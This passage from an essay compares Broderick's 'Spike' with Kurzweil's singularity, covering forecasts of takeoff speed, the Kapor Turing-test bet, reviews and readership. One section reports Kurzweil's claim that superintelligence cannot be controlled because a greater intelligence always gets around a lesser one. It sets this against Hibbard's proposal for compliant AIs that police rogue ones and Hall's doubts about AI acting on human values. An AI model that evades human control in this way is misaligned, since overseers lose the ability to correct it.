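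Yudkowsky's sum has a weakness too, since it treats research as nothing but thinking. Engineers also have to build chips and run experiments, and a faster mind doesn't make a factory finish sooner. Suppose that thinking makes up a fraction $f$ of the work and the rest can't be hurried. The $n$th doubling then takes

$$T_n = 2\left[(1-f) + \frac{f}{2^{\,n-1}}\right] \text{ years}.$$

With $f = 1$ this gives Yudkowsky's series. With $f = 0.9$ the doublings take 2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.43 years, and the time per doubling never falls below a fifth of a year, so growth is extremely fast but never infinite. With $f = 0.5$ the doubling time settles at one year, about the pace Kurzweil thought computing had already reached by 1999. So if half of the work does not speed up, Broderick's runaway becomes Kurzweil's steady climb. Broderick partly concedes this in his 2001 reply to More, where he is agnostic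 about a sudden runaway.

A campaigner for longer lives who writes as Reason (2005) argued in *Reading "The Singularity Is Near"* that people would cause much of the delay, because meetings, fundraising and decisions take about as long as ever, however fast computers are. He judged Kurzweil optimistic by at least a decade or two. He noticed that Kurzweil uses much the same argument, that complexity takes time to manage, against a takeoff lasting hours or days. But Reason also thought these limits would move once intelligence itself began to improve. His objection is therefore about when the process starts, and Broderick could accept it.

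Some readers missed Kurzweil's pause. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* describes him as predicting an almost instantaneous takeoff once computers exceed the brain and design their own successors. That prediction is much closer to Broderick's view, or at least to Yudkowsky's.

### The evidence in 2026

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI by writing code for the researchers who build them, which Broderick and Kurzweil could only imagine. Few of Kurzweil's hundred shoppers could write such code, so his comparison was out of date three years before the date he predicted for his machine.

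Besides writing code, though, researchers have to think of new methods and test them. By the formula above, the slowest part of the work soon limits the speed of the whole.

If machines do plenty of skilled work while people still direct the research, that fits Kurzweil's idea of a consolidation, but Broderick would also expect it shortly before a takeoff.

The two forecasts differ on what happens after machines can invent new methods as well as the best human researchers. If AI progress then speeds up several times over within a year or two, and keeps speeding up, Broderick was right that there would be no pause. If such machines spend a decade improving at roughly the present pace, Kurzweil was right. It seems at least as likely that AI will speed up research gradually, starting while it is well below the human level, which would leave no clear point from which to time a pause.

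Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks much more plausible now than when he chose it, and more plausible than the earliest date in Broderick's 2014 range. Whether it comes true depends on which version of the prediction is tested. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A machine that falls short of people at even one kind of task would not meet that standard.

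Kurzweil's bet is easier to win. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him $20,000, for charity, that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must also rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. Those conversations lasted five minutes, and two hours with a suspicious judge is a much harder test. The bet still has three years to run.

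### Can anyone describe what comes after?

Broderick called the future unimaginable in his 1997 subtitle, and he kept defending that idea. In July 2001 a correspondent on a mailing list remarked that people no longer used "singularity" in Vinge's original sense, and that there might be no going back. Broderick (2001), in *What is the singularity?*, replied with mock despair ("you work your fingers to the bone") and quoted Vinge on the end of the human era. In 2006 he called the changes ahead "strictly unforeseeable and mysterious". He repeated the point in a 2012 article for the Journal of Consciousness Studies, quoted in the forum post *Damien Broderick paper*. He wrote that beyond the Spike there is no pattern of reasoned expectation to map, "Merely—opacity".

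Kurzweil, by contrast, makes specific predictions. In the Futurist essay, tiny robots in the brain link people's thoughts wirelessly. People change their bodies at will, in virtual reality in the 2020s and in "real reality" in the 2040s, and keep backup copies of their minds. Intelligence then spreads through the universe at the speed of light, or faster if wormholes allow it.

Broderick and Kurzweil both start from a series of S-curves. In the 2012 passage Broderick again describes the series and concludes that nobody can see ahead, while Kurzweil projects the price of computing forty years into the future. John Smart, who studies technological acceleration and also replied to Kurzweil in 2006, suggested a way to reconcile them. He said some physical and computational trends are predictable, even though we don't know how anyone will implement the technologies. That seems right, but it gives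 Kurzweil less support than he needs, because we could reliably forecast computing power in 2045 and still know very little about what anyone will do with it.

Kurzweil's record on specific predictions is another reason for doubt. He expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before strong AI. By late 2026, AI was far ahead of nanotechnology, and factories that build things molecule by molecule did not exist. He got the order wrong within twenty years, even though forecasting is supposed to be easier for the period before the Singularity.

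But Broderick also speculated about life beyond the Spike, though he considered it opaque. He wrote novels set there, and in his 2014 introduction he predicted that AIs, uploads and ordinary humans would compete as related species do. He is more consistent in the 2006 reply, where he treats gang wars as a foreseeable danger on the way to the Singularity and says that unforeseeable changes will probably overwhelm that danger.

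### Weapons, gangs and machines

The gang wars come from *The Spike*. Broderick thought nanofactories could end poverty if somebody found a way to stop them from making lethal weapons for "any child or psychopath". Even then, he feared that people who got everything they needed without effort would have no discipline or meaning in their lives beyond local status. Young men in that position tend to fight. Drugs and entertainment might pacify them, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but he found that prospect sickening too.

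Richard Eckersley, an Australian social researcher who also answered Kurzweil in The Futurist, shared the worry about meaning and took it further. He argued that health and happiness come from personal, social and spiritual ties, and that Kurzweil's future bears almost no relation to them. He asked why anyone should pursue it. Broderick never went that far. By the time of his essay *Trans and Post* (2013), a defence of radical life extension, he counted preventing war between "restless new tribes and gangs" among the jobs that would keep ageless people busy. He now said the most frightening future was one in which only the rich and powerful could live longer.

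Kurzweil proposed to counter dangerous technology mostly with more technology. He wanted far more money for defences, and thought people would need to put defences against nanotechnology in place in the late 2010s. He was also willing to give up a few specific capabilities. He endorsed guidelines under which nanotechnologists would not build devices that can copy themselves in the wild, and in 2005 he and the computer scientist Bill Joy criticized the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. He considered broader limits unethical because they would delay cures and prolong poverty.

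That approach makes sense for a weapon but is hard to apply to a mind, as Kurzweil knew. The Futurist essay says that we can at least try to manage nanotechnology, but that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", and his book uses nearly the same words. He hoped that AI would grow out of human brains and merge with them, so that it would be us and share our values.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this far too easy. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he found it puzzling that the book's section on dangers covers threats from genetic engineering and nanobots but not AI. Kurzweil did say that AI will be us, but Hibbard asked which of us, and expected the wealthy and powerful to come first. Without regulation, he argued, the intelligence gap between humans could grow wider than the gap between people and their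 pets, and those at the top would still have all their competitive instincts. Kurzweil preferred an open market to secret government programmes for giving AI human values. Hibbard replied that nobody would want an open market in nuclear weapons, and that Kurzweil himself wanted to keep the flu genome secret.

Kurzweil claimed that no purely technical strategy can work, because a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one. Hibbard rejected this too, arguing that a greater intelligence won't do so if its designers make it not want to. He proposed building AIs that comply with regulation and using them to detect and eliminate those that don't. This answers Kurzweil's argument as stated, but designers must still know how to give a machine the right wants and how to check that they have succeeded.

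Kurzweil's hope of a merger also depends on how AI is developed. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, agreed in his own reply in The Futurist that copying the brain would be the prudent course, since the copy would include our morals. But he feared that AI would come from business software instead. Companies already ran decision software that no manager understood, and he thought it would take little more to produce a system that made better decisions than the managers, at least for the company's profits. Hall expected AI to arrive before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron, and he was right. Today's models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, but that doesn't guarantee they will act on those values.

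Broderick said little about hazardous AI in The Futurist, where the villains he described were all human. In 2014 he asked, without answering, whether designers could make hazardous AIs obedient, whether that would amount to slavery, and whether anyone could enforce friendship with a mind beyond our comprehension.

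## Tone, readers and influence

Broderick left many questions open and liked to let other people argue them out. In an excerpt from *The Spike* that appeared on Kurzweil's website in July 2001, he quotes Clemmensen's promise that soon after the singularity "everything that can be known, will be known". He follows it with Drexler's warning that nanotechnology will attract "flaky thinkers", and moves on. He often interrupts himself. He introduces Penrose as a theorist of "black holes and twistors (don't ask)", and exclaims "Twenty oh-five!" at the thought that machines might match people within ten years of Vinge's talk. Broderick told friends that the largest addition to the American edition was a long closing chapter summarizing various thinkers' views on how and when a singularity would occur.

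Kurzweil argues for one thesis with a great many charts. A reviewer on the blog ImperialViolet found the charts convincing in October 2005 and admired how straight the lines were, but thought the book would have been much better if it were a lot shorter. Kurzweil also makes numerical forecasts, while Broderick expresses doubts. In *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, Kurzweil said he could give the price of computing in 2010, or of reading one letter of DNA in 2012, and would probably be right. He compared technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the whole obeys precise laws. The comparison explains his confidence, but chip makers, unlike molecules, can respond to forecasts, and for decades the industry planned its research around keeping up with Moore's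 law.

Kurzweil sometimes sounds more like a preacher than an engineer. In a passage that Kelly reprinted, he writes that evolution moves "inexorably toward this conception of God", though it never arrives, and that freeing the mind from biology is a spiritual undertaking. Broderick, who had attended a Jesuit school and a junior seminary, was an atheist. His father had feared that science fiction would make him one, and "Luckily, he was right!", Broderick said in Locus' *Damien Broderick* (2005).

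### What reviewers thought

Broderick discussed Yudkowsky's ideas in *The Spike*, which came out when Yudkowsky was seventeen. In *Review of "The Spike"*, Yudkowsky (1997) called the book "Wrong, but interesting and informative", which he thought was the best anyone could hope for when discussing the future. He enjoyed its "casually dropped gems of information" but disliked Broderick's habit of acting shocked, in the style of the science writer Ed Regis. Yudkowsky didn't believe the shock because Broderick had spent too long on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits). He also thought it a waste of time to describe life after the singularity in human terms when people should be working out how to get there.

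Broderick admitted that he had chosen a "faux-shocked tone" because he thought general readers needed a gradual introduction to the ideas. He had told a radio interviewer in Perth that within fifty years nanotechnology would destroy and remake the whole economy, genetic engineering would rewire the body, and machines smarter than people would augment the brain, and she responded by asking what people would be wearing in 2050.

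It isn't clear that the tone helped. *THE SPIKE*, Publishers Weekly's review of the 2001 edition, called Broderick's analysis "freewheeling" and said it might bring the debate to a more mainstream audience, but warned that the vocabulary might still be too technical for the average reader. An Amazon customer was much harsher, complaining of "manic hyper-caffeinated chattiness" and needless new terms like "minting". The jacket had compared the book to Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, but the customer thought Broderick fell short of Clarke. We have the customer's review because Broderick (2001) sent it to the mailing list himself, in *what they're saying about THE SPIKE*, under the words "Truth in advertising time".

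In his January 2006 review of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kelly predicted that the book would be a "seminal document". He called its claims outrageous, but wrote that Kurzweil had footnoted, graphed and argued them so thoroughly that critics would have to answer in the same way. Kelly himself was not converted, and argued that the vertical part of the curve was a phantom. He compared the book to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, as a work that both friends and enemies would have to start with. Ehrlich's forecasts of mass famine failed, but people still argued about his book for decades, so the comparison is a compliment to Kurzweil's influence and not necessarily to his accuracy.

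Reason, the longevity campaigner who thought Kurzweil's dates too early, compared the two books in his review of *The Singularity Is Near*. He suggested two alternative titles for it: "The Modern Futurist Consensus: a Review" and "Damien Broderick's The Spike: the Extended Remix". He thought regulars in transhumanist circles would find few new ideas in it, but he also found it more comprehensive than anything before it, including Broderick's book, and praised its "unifying, easily-marketed theme". Both authors drew on the same earlier writers, and Reason thought Kurzweil had packaged the material better, so the remix joke isn't an accusation of copying.

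### Finding a copy of The Spike

In December 1996, halfway through writing the book, Broderick told the Extropians that he and his publisher hoped for a "huge" audience, and that his new word might catch on too. Australian radio gave him plenty of airtime, but in *THE SPIKE reviewed*, Broderick (1997) reported surprisingly few reviews in newspapers and magazines. He called two of them "venomous and patronising". A kinder one had just appeared in The Age, a big Melbourne newspaper.

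Americans who wanted *The Spike* had trouble buying it. One of them, Keith Elis, wrote in October 1997 that he had "struck out every time". Broderick (1997) explained in *The Spike, minting, uploads and me* that Amazon would handle a foreign book only if it had an American distributor, which his did not. Cornell University Press had found it too unacademic, and Simon & Schuster had turned it down because they had a book on a similar topic coming out. Another refusal came the following February, as Broderick (1998) told the list in *THE SPIKE in America*, from an American editor who feared that technology was moving so fast that the book would be out of date before it could appear. Broderick was "flabbergasted", because most of it concerned things he didn't expect until about 2030. But when he found a New York publisher, Broderick (1999) conceded in *THE SPIKE in the USA by end of 2000* that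 so much had happened in three years that the book did need revising.

Broderick (1998) doubted that he had by then sold as many as 5,000 copies of *The Spike*, a figure he thought equivalent to 45,000 in the United States. The equivalent is more than 70,000, since the United States had almost fifteen times Australia's population. Open Road Media's *damien broderick*, a publisher's biography, calls the book an Australian popular-science bestseller. This can be consistent with his estimate, because a few thousand copies may be enough to lead a small category in a small country.

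The 2001 Tor edition solved the distribution problem, but Broderick still saw little effect. In *Singularity/Spike/whatever*, Broderick (2002) wrote that the impact of his word had been "restricted mostly to Australia". Goodreads' *The Spike Quotes* lists 85 reader ratings and six reviews. Goodreads opened in 2007, so its count misses many early readers, but 85 is still few for a book from a major New York publisher. In 2006, Kelly still described the singularity as "a new idea, not widely known".

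### Kurzweil's audience

*The Singularity Is Near* was in its fourth printing two months after publication and had been number one on Amazon in both science and philosophy. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had led Amazon's science list and been translated into nine languages. These figures come from Richard Foster, who introduced Kurzweil at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Kurzweil repeated those for the 2005 book in an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006). Foster very likely got them from Kurzweil or his publisher, so they amount to one source. They also don't measure how many copies he sold, because a printing can be any size and a book can top an Amazon category briefly. The reprints do show that demand exceeded the first printing.

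In August 2005 the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on AI, offered donors signed advance copies of *The Singularity Is Near*. According to the institute's *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil promised to add $200 for each of the first five people who gave $200. From 2006 the institute ran annual conferences called Singularity Summits. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that the host of the 2009 summit introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there. The reporter thought there was some truth in that but was unimpressed by Kurzweil's talk, which ran twenty minutes over and repeated favourite lines from the book. A few people tried unsuccessfully to start a standing ovation.

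In his Council talk and his ACM Ubiquity interview, six weeks apart, Kurzweil told the same story about a brain researcher who allows eighteen months for each ion channel, adds them up and concludes that the job will take a century. Such repetition is tiresome for a reporter who has read the book, but it meant that everyone else heard the same short, clear account of the singularity wherever he went. In 2008 he founded Singularity University with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the XPRIZE competitions, to teach executives and entrepreneurs about fast-changing technologies.

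Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) opens with praise from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who wrote that few people had done as much as Kurzweil to shape how the world thinks about AI. Diamandis called him "the greatest oracle of our digital age". These endorsements are advertising, and Diamandis was hardly a neutral judge, but they show that people of that standing were willing to praise Kurzweil publicly.

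Reviewers were divided. The New Republic thought the machines were proving Kurzweil right. Sam Kean, a science writer, was less sure in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*. He began with an expert who said in 2014 that computers were at least twenty years away from interpreting images on their own. Google released a program that did it a month later. But Kean objected that food takes time to grow however fast farmers exchange information, and that researchers must still test drugs on living bodies. He also asked how people could plug their brains into machines that, by Kurzweil's own account, think quite differently. He thought the insistence that the Singularity was close spoiled an "otherwise sharp and provocative book".

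### What happened to "the Spike"

Broderick argued in 2002 that "spike" is easier to remember than "singularity" because it has one syllable rather than five, and that "singularity" means nothing to most people outside mathematics and physics. But he already doubted that his word would catch on, and pointed out that everyone says "microwave oven" although "radar oven" is shorter. He also expected that "Kurzweil's book will crush my neologism in one fat blow", evidently referring to *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out more than three years later.

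A correspondent named Hal pointed out that the word "spike" suggests something that goes up and then comes straight down. Broderick called this the term's "principal drawback", but said it gave him a chance to explain to audiences how a series of S-curves can add up to one steep climb. He joked that "the Wall" would be more accurate but impossible to sell. Brad Ideas' *Better word than "singularity"* made the same objection in 2008, dismissed "the spike" as "just plain wrong" and proposed "the takeoff".

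Broderick kept using the term "spike", for instance in *Racing toward the spike* (2004), a chapter in an MIT Press collection, but hardly anyone else did. Later authors chose Vinge's word, "singularity", even for their titles, as James Miller did with *Singularity Rising*, another popular book on machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces this sense of "singularity" to an article Vinge wrote for Omni magazine in 1983. Broderick had hoped to replace the word, but a contributor to the dictionary's research file submitted a passage from *The Spike* as an example of its use.

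### Who gets the credit

In his 2012 article for the Journal of Consciousness Studies, Broderick claimed that *The Spike* was the first book-length treatment of the singularity. In 1996 he had expected it to be only "one of the first" to bring these ideas to a general audience. Worlds Without End's *Damien Broderick* repeats the 2012 claim, but an author biography is poor evidence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* provides better support, listing two book-length nonfiction treatments, Broderick's and one by Ray Hammond from 2007.

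Broderick was not the first to write a book about the idea underlying the singularity, since Moravec's *Mind Children* and Kurzweil's 1990 book had already dealt with machines that match or surpass people. His claim to be first seems to hold if only nonfiction books about Vinge's singularity by that name count. Vinge had written only an essay and novels about it, and Kurzweil's 1999 book was titled and framed around a different theme.

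The encyclopedia starts from Vinge's essay and lists Kurzweil only under further reading, but readers elsewhere are more likely to meet the idea through Kurzweil. The New Yorker wrote in 2011 of what "Raymond Kurzweil, in accents both ominous and worshipful, calls 'the Singularity'". Kean credited Kurzweil with naming it, though Vinge had used the word in print 22 years before the book Kean was describing. A post in The New Atlantis called *The Singularity Is Near* "probably now the standard introductory text", but recommended a six-page article by Kurzweil to anyone who found the book long and repetitive.

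When Broderick died in April 2025, the people who wrote about him remembered him as a novelist and critic. Black Gate's *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), by his friend Rich Horton, lists *The Spike* among his most notable science books but mentions neither the singularity nor Kurzweil. Horton gives more attention to the short stories and to the term "virtual reality", which Broderick seems to have coined in a 1982 novel. Koval's *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist* also mentions the term and Broderick's book on life extension. SF Encyclopedia, in an entry updated that month, calls *The Spike* "a notable study" and suggests that his most influential book was one on postmodern science fiction. Horton was writing for a science fiction magazine, so one would expect him to put the novels first. Still, an old friend would probably have mentioned it if many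 people had learned about the singularity from *The Spike*.

Neither Broderick nor Kurzweil was the early transhumanists' main source for the idea of the singularity. They already had Vinge's essay, which is free online and fills nine pages in one printed copy, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Clemmensen traced *The Spike* to discussions that members of the transhumanists' mailing list had begun the year before, so many of its ideas came to Broderick from them. Yudkowsky still found information in the book that was new to him, and he especially liked Broderick's distinction between three meanings of the singularity. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died* credits Vinge as one of the first to formulate and popularize the idea, and both Broderick and Kurzweil built on his work.

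### Why Kurzweil reached more people

Distribution is the easiest explanation to document for the smaller influence of *The Spike*, but it covers only the first few years. *The Spike* didn't reach American readers until the Tor edition of 2001, two years after *The Age of Spiritual Machines* went on sale. Distribution can't explain why the Tor edition made so little difference.

The evidence for Kurzweil's fame is stronger. Foster spent most of his introduction on the reading machine, the synthesizer, the National Medal of Technology and twelve honorary doctorates before turning to the books. Kurzweil had also spoken at the Council about his previous book six years earlier, so he had a platform before *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Bill Gates once said that nobody was better than Kurzweil at predicting the future of AI. Broderick was an unpaid research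 associate at the University of Melbourne, which covered his email and photocopying in return for counting his publications.

Naming a definite year probably helped Kurzweil too. In February 2011 *Time* ran the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Broderick's Spike recedes as you approach it, so it gave editors no year to print. But *The Age of Spiritual Machines* sold well six years before Kurzweil settled on 2045, so the date can explain only part of his success. His tone may have helped in the same way. Readers complained that both writers were hard going, so readability is unlikely to explain Kurzweil's greater success. He was easier to summarize, as *Reason*'s reviewer noticed when he praised the marketable theme.

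Timing is a weaker explanation. The American edition of *The Spike* came out in early 2001, as the dot-com boom was collapsing, while *The Singularity Is Near* came out after people had got used to search engines and iPods. This difference in timing might have made readers more receptive to the later book, but none of the reviewers gives it as a reason.

Kurzweil spent the two decades after *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) promoting its thesis through conferences, a teaching institution and a sequel. Broderick never wrote a sequel to *The Spike*. He kept writing essays about the singularity, but his books after 2001 were mostly novels, criticism and anthologies, with others on the paranormal and time travel.
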